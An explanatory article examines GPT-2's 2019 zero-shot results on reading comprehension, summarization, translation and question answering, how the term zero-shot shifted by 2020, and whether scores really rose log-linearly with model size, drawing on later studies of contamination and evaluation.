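# GPT-2's zero-shot task performance and model size

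## The four models and what "zero-shot" meant

On 14 February 2019 the San Francisco AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a computer model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of web pages. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 could nonetheless manage rudimentary reading comprehension, summarization, translation and question answering, with no training on any of those tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper released the same day, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described four models they had trained, of which GPT-2 was the largest. They wrote that greater capacity "improves performance in a log-linear fashion across tasks", meaning that each doubling of a model's size adds the same number of points to its score. OpenAI later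 drew on this result in arguing for GPT-3, its much larger model of 2020.

### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The pieces are called tokens and may be whole words or fragments of words, though people often say "next word" for short. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

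The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability.

In 2018 researchers mostly treated such a model as a starting point. For example, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, first trained OpenAI's earlier model GPT, now usually called GPT-1, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Then, for each task separately, they trained it further on examples labelled with the right answer, such as school exam questions with the correct option marked. This second stage, called fine-tuning, changes the parameters, so each task ends up with its own version of the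 model. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. But somebody has to supply the labelled examples, and the datasets in that paper had from a few thousand to about 550,000 of them. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, also suggests that training on one task at a time produced "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Its experiment left out fine-tuning.

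### The four WebText models

All four models are Transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 that processes text through a stack of layers. Each token's representation draws on the tokens before it. The larger models have more layers, and each layer uses more numbers to represent a token.

| Parameters as published | Corrected count | Layers | Width | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
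| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 | February 2019 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | May 2019 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | August 2019 |
| 1,542M | 1,558M | 48 | 1,600 | November 2019 |

The smallest model matches GPT-1 in size, and the second smallest matches the largest version of BERT, Google's 2018 model. Radford and colleagues called only the largest model GPT-2, but OpenAI's release documents soon applied the name to all four, which is why people now speak of "GPT-2 small". The release dates differ because OpenAI held the larger models back, fearing misuse such as mass-produced fake news articles. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine-month release process.

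The table has a second column because OpenAI miscounted the models' parameters. In the notes to its code repository, *gpt-2*, the company wrote that "our original parameter counts were wrong due to an error", in the paper as well as in the blog posts. It was using the corrected figures by August 2019, in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The notes do not explain the error, but it may have come from counting with GPT-1's vocabulary of roughly 40,000 tokens instead of the new models' 50,257. That would lose about 8, 10, 13 and 16 million parameters, close to the actual gaps of 7, 10, 12 and 16 million. The error hardly matters for the claim about size, because on either set of counts the models grow by factors of about 2.9, 2.2 and 2.0 going down the table. The paper calls the sizes "approximately log-uniformly spaced", though the first step is somewhat larger than the other two.

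All four models were trained on WebText, a dataset that OpenAI built for the purpose. Crawls of the whole web contain a lot of unintelligible text, and paying people to filter it would have cost too much, so the team used approval from users of Reddit, a discussion site, as a filter. They collected every outbound link that had received at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of users' approval, which gave them 45 million links. After extracting the text, dropping links from later than December 2017 and removing duplicates, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, totaling 40 GB.

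OpenAI also removed Wikipedia pages and pages in languages other than English from WebText. Many test datasets draw on Wikipedia, so training on it would have made the model's results on those tests hard to assess. A language detector later found about 10 MB of French still in WebText, roughly 1/500 of the amount researchers then commonly used to train translation systems without paired sentences.

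Size was therefore the main difference between the models, but the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also varied. Radford and colleagues tuned it by hand for each model, using a 5 percent sample of WebText held out from training. This was a sensible way to give each model a fair chance, since a rate that suits a small network can be wrong for a large one, but it means that differences between the models reflect both their size and how well they were tuned. Radford and colleagues reported that all four models still underfit WebText and that their predictions on held-out text were still improving with further training. They did not report how long they trained each one.

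### Why next-word prediction might teach tasks

The authors had a reason to expect that such models would pick up tasks, and it starts from how a language model handles a whole text. The probability of a text *x* made of tokens *s₁* to *sₙ* is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Performing a single task, such as translating English into French, amounts to estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given the English one. The same English paragraph could be input for translation or summarization, so a system that handles many tasks must also take the task into account and estimate p(output | input, task).

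Earlier designers often built the task into the model's architecture, with separate components for separate tasks. *The natural language decathlon* (McCann et al., 2018) showed that the task could more simply be written as text. A translation example becomes one string, consisting of the words "translate to french", followed by the English text and then the French text. p(output | input, task) is then the probability of the last part of the string given the earlier parts, which a language model already computes.

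The paper then argues that the best solution to ordinary language modeling is also a best solution to the supervised translation task. Supervised training on such strings would penalize errors only on the French tokens, whereas ordinary language-model training penalizes errors on every token, including the French ones. A model with the lowest possible penalty over the whole string cannot improve on the French part, because doing so would lower the total further.

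This is true of a perfect model, but no real model is perfect. Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy" and said the practical question was whether training could get near that optimum. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models learned several tasks from strings of this kind, but much more slowly than under direct supervision.

Web pages are also messier than strings that begin with an instruction, but they do contain people performing tasks in passing. The paper reproduces several examples from WebText. In one, a man says that the word "perfume" sounds better in French, as "parfum". In another, a writer cites the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then translates it as "Patented without government warranty". To predict the English words well, a model has to use the French ones. The paper speculates that a language model with enough capacity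 would begin to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

Capacity matters because passages containing translations make up a tiny part of WebText. A small model gains more by using its parameters for common patterns like grammar and spelling, and only a larger one has room for the rest. This is a reason to expect scores to rise with size, but not at any particular rate or along any particular curve.

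OpenAI already had some evidence of the effect. In a short passage of the GPT-1 paper, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues put forward much the same hypothesis and tested it by getting the model to do four tasks before any fine-tuning:

- To judge whether a sentence was acceptable English, they checked whether its average log-probability per token passed a threshold.
- To judge sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a sentence and looked at whether "positive" or "negative" was the likelier next word.
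- For exam questions about a passage, they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average log-probability.
- For sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, they substituted each of the two candidates and kept the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

In the 2018 analysis, performance rose steadily as training went on. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's later paper on the image model CLIP, says this analysis "served as the basis for GPT-2". The 2018 curves followed one model through its training, while the 2019 curves compare finished models of different sizes. The four tasks in the 2019 claim also required the model to write the answer itself, whereas in 2018 it only had to score sentences or choose between options that the researchers supplied.

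### Four prompts under one name

The term "zero-shot" was established before it was applied to language models. In computer vision, it usually refers to recognizing kinds of object that were absent from the training images. Radford and colleagues used it to mean performing a task "without any parameter or architecture modification". Their definition doesn't limit the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts to write, and the prompts for the four tasks differed a good deal.

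For summarization, the team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each prompt was an article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people often put before a summary of a long post online. The prompt contained no sample summaries. The model then generated 100 tokens, choosing each at random from the two most likely candidates, and the team took the first three sentences as the summary. "TL;DR:" acted as an implicit instruction, and the summaries were worse without it.

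The reading comprehension test used CoQA, a dataset of documents paired with conversations about them. Some questions, such as "Why?", make sense only in light of the earlier conversation. The model received the document, the conversation so far and a final "A:", then generated the most likely token at each step. In one published example, the document describes the torch relay before the 2008 Olympics. It is followed by eight questions with mostly short answers, and then the question of whether the relay climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest", while most of the people who had answered the same question wrote "yes".

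Those eight earlier answers are part of the test item, since nobody could follow the conversation without them, so it seems fair to call the test zero-shot. But like worked examples, they also show the model that a question about this document gets a brief reply. The amount of this help varies, and the first question in a conversation has none because no answers come before it.

There is much less room for argument about translation. The prompt held a series of pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The first sentence the model generated counted as its translation. The prompt didn't name the task, so the model had to work it out from the pairs. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" states that the pairs were included to help the model do this.

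Radford and colleagues did the same for question answering, using Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The model had no document to consult and could draw only on what its parameters had retained from WebText. The prompt opened with sample questions and answers, which they said helped the model infer the dataset's short answer style. They did not say how many pairs they used in either test, but the number was limited because the models could take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

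### The definitions of 2020

Today almost anyone in the field would call the translation and question-answering tests few-shot. The change in usage came from OpenAI itself. In a footnote to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that "zero-shot transfer" was potentially ambiguous. They explained that the older method was zero-shot in that it didn't update the parameters, but that it often supplied demonstrations in the prompt and so "is not truly learning from zero examples". Five of the six GPT-2 authors also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

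Brown and colleagues sorted the possibilities by how much task-specific data each one needs:

- **Fine-tuning** updates the parameters, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.
- **Few-shot** leaves the parameters alone and puts several worked examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 in their own tests.
- **One-shot** allows a single worked example along with a description of the task.
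- **Zero-shot** allows no examples at all, only an instruction in ordinary language.

They regarded the last setting as the hardest, and in some cases "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form the answer should take without seeing an example. The sample pairs had eased this difficulty for GPT-2. They used the term "in-context learning" for what happens inside the prompt, and left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognizes one from its training.

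Under these definitions, summarization is the only one of the four tests that is plainly zero-shot, though CoQA probably qualifies too. The distinction matters most when comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, because the GPT-3 paper reports separate scores for each setting. The proper comparison for GPT-2's published Natural Questions result, which counted as zero-shot in 2019, is GPT-3's few-shot score.

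## Scores on reading comprehension, summarization, translation and question answering

In its announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2's scores on the four tasks as "far from state-of-the-art". Its performance also varied widely between tasks. On reading comprehension, GPT-2 scored about as well as systems trained on the task, while its summaries scored about the same as sentences picked at random from the article. Each task uses a different measure, so scores in this table can be compared only within a row.

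| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | Weak comparison | Strong comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | F1 | 55 | three of four trained baselines, 55 or lower | people, 89 |
| Summarization | ROUGE average | 21.40 | three random sentences, 20.98 | best trained system, 32.75 |
| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 | several unsupervised systems of 2017, below 11.5 | best unsupervised system, 33.5 |
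| English to French | BLEU | 5 | word-by-word dictionary, slightly above 5 | none reported |
| Question answering | exact match | 4.1% | most common answer for each question type, 1.0% | retrieval systems, 30 to 50% |

### Reading comprehension

F1 measures how far a model's answer shares its words with an answer that a person wrote. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's words that appear in the human answer, with recall (R), the share of the human answer's words that the model produced:

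F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the CoQA item about the Olympic torch relay, one question is where the race began, and the human answer is "Olympia, Greece". A model that answered only "Greece" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 67 on a scale of 100. The overall score is the average over all questions, so an F1 of 55 doesn't mean 55 percent of the answers were right.

GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, equalling or beating three of Radford and colleagues' four baseline systems. All four baselines had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs from the dataset. The best system trained on CoQA, which was built on BERT, was already close to the human score of 89.

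How much comprehension this involved is less clear. Radford and colleagues looked through the answers and found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. This shortcut takes some grasp of the question, because the model has to recognize that "who" calls for a person. But in a short document with two or three names, such a guess will often be right even if the model hasn't worked out who did what. The paper doesn't report how many of the 55 points came from these guesses.

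F1 can also be too harsh. Asked whether the relay climbed any mountains, GPT-2 answered "Everest", which scores zero against "yes" although the document supports it. The human answers also contain mistakes. Two of the eight that precede this question contradict the document, and one of them gives the relay's length as seven days instead of 129. Such errors lower every system's score and presumably help explain why people reach only 89. Even so, reading comprehension was GPT-2's best result of the four tasks.

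### Summarization

ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Radford and colleagues reported each as an F1 score, along with the average of the three.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
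|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system (Bottom-Up Sum) | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older trained neural network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the hint | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

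GPT-2's summaries scored 0.42 points higher on average than three random sentences from the article, but lower on ROUGE-2. Random sentences have an advantage on ROUGE-2 because all their word pairs come straight from the article, and the reference summaries reuse much of its phrasing. The references also draw heavily on the opening of the article, where reporters put the main facts, so copying the first three sentences scores within 1.20 points of the best trained system and about 10 points above GPT-2.

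The bottom row gives GPT-2's score without "TL;DR:", the cue to summarize. The score is 6.4 points lower than with the cue, and well below the score for random sentences. The cue therefore changed what the model did, which is good evidence that GPT-2 had learned from web pages what tends to follow "TL;DR:". This supports the paper's idea that a language model picks up tasks from text. But the drop shows little about how well GPT-2 summarizes when given the cue, and the comparison with random sentences is discouraging on that point.

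Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's summaries look like summaries but often focus on the later parts of the article or confuse details, such as how many cars were in a crash. One published sample, about luxury submarines, gives a vessel's maximum depth as 984 feet and then says it can reach the bottom of the ocean. Another summarizes an article about a Yemeni grandmother whose family fled an air raid, but it describes the war in general and leaves the family out.

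### Whether ROUGE was a fair judge

A good summary can score badly on ROUGE if its wording differs from the reference. The references for this dataset are also odd targets, because they are the bullet-point highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail published with their articles. In one of the paper's samples, about a replica of a prehistoric cave in France, the reference mixes up the names of the replica and the original, while GPT-2's summary distinguishes the two.

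Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, showed that ROUGE scores can differ greatly from readers' preferences. They compared three models: a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as requests; BRIO, which was fine-tuned to write the CNN and Daily Mail highlights; and T0, which was fine-tuned on many tasks including that one. For 100 recent CNN articles, readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best 58 percent of the time, BRIO's 36 percent and T0's 8 percent. Yet on the standard test articles GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE scores of the three, below even the published scores for copying the first three sentences.

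So a low ROUGE score doesn't prove that a summary is bad, but that alone doesn't explain GPT-2's low scores. BRIO and T0 had learned the style of the highlights from training examples, which raised their ROUGE scores. Three random sentences have no such advantage, and GPT-2 barely beat them. The tuned GPT-3 also outscored GPT-2, with a ROUGE-2 of 11.31 on CNN articles and 14.24 on Daily Mail articles, against GPT-2's 8.27 on the two combined.

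Human ratings can help show which gaps in the ROUGE table matter. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, paid people to rate summaries by ten language models. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-L ranked the systems in much the same order as the relevance ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be an identical order. When one language model scored more than 5 ROUGE-L points above another, it usually had better human ratings too. By that rule, readers would probably have noticed GPT-2's 7.11-point gain from the hint. Its 1.06-point lead over random sentences is too small to mean much.

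The ten models did not include GPT-2, but they included two untuned versions of GPT-3, one smaller than GPT-2 (350 million parameters) and one larger (6.7 billion). With only an instruction in the prompt, both averaged below 2 out of 5 for coherence and for relevance on these articles. The highlights scored 3.20 for coherence and 3.94 for relevance. An instruction-tuned model, which Zhang and colleagues believed to have 350 million parameters, scored 4.02 and 4.26, well above the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. They concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to zero-shot summarization.

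When Zhang and colleagues put five sample summaries in the prompt, however, the small untuned model's ratings rose to 3.73 and 3.85. It had scored poorly before largely because it did not attempt the right task in the right form. GPT-2, which saw no sample summaries, may have had the same problem. Its 1,024-token limit left little room for samples, since the average CNN article in the dataset is about 760 words long.

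Instruction tuning improved the summaries of some recent small models but made almost no difference to others. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 articles, without giving them sample summaries. They compared the results with reference summaries written by larger language models, which brought automatic scores closer to human ratings. They scored the results with BertScore, which uses a neural network to compare meaning. Qwen2, a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 71.38 without instruction tuning and 71.40 with it. Xu and colleagues considered scores above 70 comparable to those of much larger models. GPT-Neo, a 2021 model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 57.30, in the range where they found that models struggle to summarize at all. Tuning raised the score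 of the smallest Llama 3.2 model from 60.17 to 72.16.

A model of GPT-2's size can write decent news summaries, sometimes without separate instruction tuning. The improvement since 2021 most likely comes from more and better training text, which may include many written instructions and answers, but Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Translation

BLEU measures how many of the words and phrases of up to four words in a translation also appear in a human translation. Output that is too short gets a lower score, and a perfect match scores 100.

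GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each English word with its French equivalent from an automatically built dictionary. It did better from French into English, scoring 11.5, which Radford and colleagues attributed to its strong command of English. That score beat several early unsupervised translation systems, which learn from separate collections of French and English with no paired sentences. The best such system at the time scored 33.5.

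The paper's samples illustrate the translation quality behind the score of 11.5. One French sentence reports a man's explanation that free hernia surgery would let him work again. GPT-2's version includes "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel", which is passable English but means nearly the opposite. Two of the errors are English words spelled similarly to the French ones. "Gratuite" (free) became "gratuity", and "travailler" (to work) became "travel".

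Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, saw similar mistakes in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained on nine languages. They saved 200 snapshots during training and tested each one on translating single words. Early on, the model mostly copied words from the prompt, and its first correct translations were of words that look alike in both languages. It began to translate words that look different only after about 11 billion tokens of training. When prompted to translate the German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it once produced "irréparable". GPT-2 may have stopped at a similar stage because it saw too little French in training, but the few published samples are weak evidence for that.

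GPT-2's ability to translate at all surprised Radford and colleagues, because WebText contained only about 10 MB of French. Later work makes it less surprising. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched several supposedly English datasets for other languages, including OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. They estimated that only about 0.3 percent of OpenWebText's roughly 6.4 billion tokens were non-English, but that this still amounted to 18.6 million tokens, including 2.5 million in French.

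They also checked 200 of the lines their software had flagged as non-English. Of these, 175 were entirely in a foreign language, and two contained a passage with its translation. Their search went line by line, so it would tend to miss a French phrase inside an English sentence, like the remark about "parfum" in WebText. Such phrases may be more useful for learning to translate than whole pages of French.

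Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, tested how much such passages contribute to translation. They found more than 30 million unintentionally included translated sentence pairs in the training data of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. They then trained smaller models with and without the 0.5 percent of examples that contained such pairs. At 1 billion parameters, removing these examples lowered the average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1. At 8 billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2, so the larger model depended on them less.

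Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, provide the closest comparison with GPT-2. Their models had 1.35 billion parameters, received five worked examples in the prompt and took a French–English test from the same 2014 collection. The training text was half English and half French, with about 60 billion tokens of each:

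| Training text | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 28.6 | 25.4 |
| No documents that mix the two languages | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Only translated documents put back | 28.8 | 22.7 |
| Only other mixed-language documents put back | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The mixed documents were 2.4 percent of the corpus, and translations were about 15 percent of those. A model trained without any of them, but on tens of billions of tokens of French, scored only about 4 BLEU points higher than GPT-2 on translation into English. The two papers may have calculated BLEU a little differently, but the result still suggests that a few translations can matter more than a lot of ordinary French. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) found the same pattern for individual words. Models translated a word correctly more often if it had appeared near its translation in the training text.

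None of these experiments used WebText, so they support the explanation for GPT-2 only by analogy. The analogy is strong, though, because WebText contained some translations and the explanation fits the GPT-2 paper's hypothesis about how language models learn tasks.

### Question answering

Radford and colleagues scored answers to Natural Questions by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as a reference answer. GPT-2 got 4.1 percent of the questions right. The smallest of the four WebText models did no better than the 1.0 percent scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where". Systems that search for a relevant document and take the answer from it scored between 30 and 50 percent.

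Unlike GPT-2, those systems could look things up. A footnote gives a fairer but very small comparison. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, who had "previously thought of himself as good at random trivia", tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions as GPT-2 and got 14 right. The footnote first gives his score as 17, which includes three questions he missed but, it says, should have known.

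GPT-2 answered few questions correctly, but the probability it assigned to each answer helped to identify the correct ones. Radford and colleagues described GPT-2 as well calibrated, which means that answers it gives a 60 percent probability, for example, are correct about 60 percent of the time. On the 1 percent of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1 percent of the time, which implies about 3.5 percent on the rest.

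The paper lists GPT-2's 30 most confident answers, of which 22 are correct. The correct answers include Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* and Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK. Several of the wrong answers name something closely connected with the question. GPT-2 answered Montana when asked which state forms Montana's western boundary, and Janet Yellen, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, when asked who appoints its chair. It also named Peter Dinklage as the actor who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones*, though he plays another character in the series.

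## Whether performance rose log-linearly with model size

Model size clearly mattered for question answering. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many Natural Questions correctly as the smallest of the four WebText models, which puts the smallest model's score at about 0.8 percent. But the paper's abstract makes the more specific claim that performance improved log-linearly with model size "across tasks".

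### What log-linear means

A score is log-linear in model size if it follows the formula

score = a + b × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants for a given task. The constant b is the number of points gained each time the model becomes ten times larger. Doubling the model adds about 0.3 × b, whether it starts with 100 million parameters or a billion. On a chart that spaces 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion evenly along the horizontal axis, log-linear scores form a straight line.

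Performance rises log-linearly with model size if each doubling in size adds the same number of points. This is a stronger claim than that larger models do better. If four models, each twice the size of the one before, scored 40, 50, 55 and 56, performance would rise with size but not log-linearly, because the gain per doubling would shrink from 10 points to 1.

A log-linear score is also different from a power law, which researchers often use to describe how a model's loss falls with size. Loss is the average penalty for the model's predictions, and it is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Under a power law,

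loss = c × N⁻ᵏ

so each tenfold increase in size removes the same percentage of the loss. If that percentage were 20, a loss of 4.0 would fall to 3.2 and then to 2.56. A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in task scores. The probability of a correct answer can grow for a long time before that answer becomes the likeliest one, and only then does the exact-match score change.

Radford and colleagues compared their results with a 2017 analysis by Joel Hestness and colleagues, which had found power laws. Radford's group called its own experiments "much noisier across tasks" but thought they suggested similar trends that continued past a billion parameters. This description is more cautious than the one in the abstract.

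### What the paper reports for the headline tasks

The main evidence for the claim that performance rose log-linearly with model size is a chart of the four models' scores on reading comprehension, French-to-English translation, summarization and question answering. The paper doesn't tabulate any of these scores by model size or fit a line to them. Scores for the two middle-sized models have to be read off the chart, so they are approximate.

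For question answering, at least, the text gives enough information to work out the scores of the smallest and largest models. The score rose from about 0.8 to 4.1 percent, or about 3 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. These two scores can't test whether the rise was log-linear, because a straight line fits any two points. The formula also fails for small enough models, because the line reaches zero at about 64 million parameters and gives negative scores below that.

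Radford and colleagues also wrote that models had to reach a certain size before they could beat trivial baselines at translation or question answering. This sounds more like a flat stretch followed by a rise than a straight line. A score might still look log-linear over the range where it is rising, but that slope would be little use for predicting how smaller models score.

### LAMBADA

The paper tabulates results by model size for its language-modeling tests, so readers can check the log-linear description on those. One of them is LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. People need at least 50 tokens of context to guess the word.

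GPT-2's mistakes on LAMBADA were mostly words that could reasonably continue the sentence but not end it. Radford and colleagues therefore added a filter that ruled out stop words (very common words such as "the"), which raised GPT-2's accuracy from 52.66 to 63.24 percent. The table below shows the filtered score for GPT-2, and presumably for the smaller models too. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and parameter counts.

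| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gain per tenfold increase in size | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 45.99 | n/a | 46.9 |
| 345M | 55.48 | 20.2 | 54.2 |
| 762M | 60.12 | 13.5 | 59.5 |
| 1,542M | 63.24 | 10.2 | 64.2 |

The rate of gain in the third column halves between the first step and the last, whereas it would be the same at every step if the scores were exactly log-linear. The pattern is almost the same with OpenAI's corrected parameter counts, which give rates of 20.8, 13.7 and 10.3.

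The least-squares line has a slope of about 15.5 points per tenfold increase in model size, or 4.7 per doubling. It misses each score by only about 1 point, so "log-linear" is a fair rough summary of the four results. But the line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, as a straight line fitted to a flattening curve would be.

On LAMBADA, a log-linear fit to the three smaller models would have predicted 66.0 percent accuracy for GPT-2, 2.8 points too high, even though GPT-2 was only twice the size of the next largest model. A fit to all four models would reach 100 percent at about 317 billion parameters. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so any log-linear rise must eventually level off, and the slowdown was already visible in the 2019 LAMBADA scores.

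A power law doesn't fit the LAMBADA results exactly either. The paper gives each model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty that converts directly to loss. GPT-2's perplexity of 8.63 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8 or 9 equally likely words. Converted to loss, the four results are 3.56, 2.75, 2.39 and 2.16, from the smallest model to the largest. Under a simple power law, loss would fall by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in model size, but here the rate of decline drops from 42 percent to 34 and then 28.

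### The Children's Book Test and the other datasets

The Children's Book Test removes a word from a passage and offers ten candidates to fill the gap. The model's answer is the candidate that makes the sentence most probable. Radford and colleagues reported results for missing common nouns and for missing named entities, such as characters' names.

| Model | Common nouns (%) | Named entities (%) |
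|---|---|---|
| 117M | 87.65 | 83.40 |
| 345M | 92.35 | 87.10 |
| 762M | 93.45 | 88.00 |
| 1,542M | 93.30 | 89.05 |

On common nouns, most of the improvement came with the first increase in model size, and the score dipped slightly with the last. The validation set has 2,000 common-noun questions, so the dip amounts to three questions and could easily be chance. The overall flattening is much larger than that. It is probably due as much to the test as to the models, since the 345M model already got more than 92 percent right, which left larger models little room to improve.

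Accuracy on named entities had more room to improve, but it also rose fastest between the two smallest models, by 7.9 points per tenfold increase in model size. The rate was 2.6 points between the second and third models and 3.4 between the two largest.

The full table covers ten measures on eight datasets, which gives 30 steps from one model to the next size up. Results improved in all but one, the dip on common nouns. This strongly supports the weaker claim that larger models did better. But when perplexities are converted to loss, the last step brought less improvement per tenfold increase in model size than the first on nine of the ten measures. The exception was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where improvement kept up its initial pace.

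None of this shows how the curves are shaped for the four headline tasks, in which the model has to write an answer. Scores on those tasks were further from the ceiling, so their curves may have flattened less.

### Whether memorized text explains the rise

Larger models can store more of their training text. If the test material also appeared in WebText, performance might have risen with size partly because larger models had memorized more of the answers. Radford and colleagues checked for overlap by recording every eight-word sequence in WebText, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and looking for the same sequences in the test data.

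On average, 3.2 percent of the sequences in the common language-modeling test sets also appeared in WebText, while 5.9 percent appeared in the test sets' own training sets. WebText did contain *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in the Children's Book Test, so the team instead reported scores on the validation set, which had no significant overlap.

WebText contained about 15 percent of the documents in CoQA's news category, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on those. The team estimated that this overlap added 0.5 to 1.0 points to the total score of 55 across all categories. WebText could not have contained CoQA's questions and answers, because CoQA came out after the latest links in WebText. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap with WebText lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

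The paper doesn't break down the effects of overlap by model size, but they are too small to produce the trend. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 17 points higher than the smallest model, and overlap would account for only 0.3 of those points even if the smallest model gained nothing from it.

The four models' results on WebText are further evidence against memorization. A model that mainly memorized its training text would predict that text much better than new text from the same source. Radford and colleagues found that the models performed similarly on both, and that performance on both improved together as the models grew.

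The check would miss reworded passages, though, and the paper reports no overlap figures for the summarization or translation tests. WebText probably contained some of the summarization articles too, since many of them come from CNN, as CoQA's news documents do. GPT-2's poor summaries suggest that any overlap didn't help it much. For question answering, the team found that none of the 30 questions GPT-2 answered most confidently appeared in WebText. The facts must often have been there, but that test measures recall of facts from training.

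### Later tests of the released models

The log-linear relationship with size did not always hold when other researchers tested the released models on tasks that OpenAI had not chosen. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 models on oLMpics, a set of small reasoning tests that includes comparing two people's ages, and found no clear trend with size.

The trend could reverse on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions or superstitions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested GPT-2 and several other model families and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. One explanation is that larger models are better at imitating human writing, including the mistakes people repeat.

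These results narrow the claim that performance rose log-linearly "across tasks" more than they contradict the 2019 measurements. Radford and colleagues expected that there were "undoubtedly many practical tasks" on which GPT-2 did no better than random guessing, which means that greater size had not yet improved performance on them.

A broader measure of GPT-2 comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, whose open-source project nanochat trains small language models cheaply. He compares them with GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of abilities such as reading comprehension, common sense and factual knowledge. Because guessing earns more on some tests than on others, each accuracy is first adjusted with a formula given in nanochat's *core metric*:

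adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

For example, answering half the questions correctly on a test with four options per question gives a score of (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. GPT-2's average score is 0.2565, about a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect score.

CORE differs from the 2019 experiment. Its prompts typically include worked examples, and many of its tests only require the model to choose between options. A model that matches GPT-2 on CORE might therefore be better or worse than GPT-2 at writing a summary or a translation.

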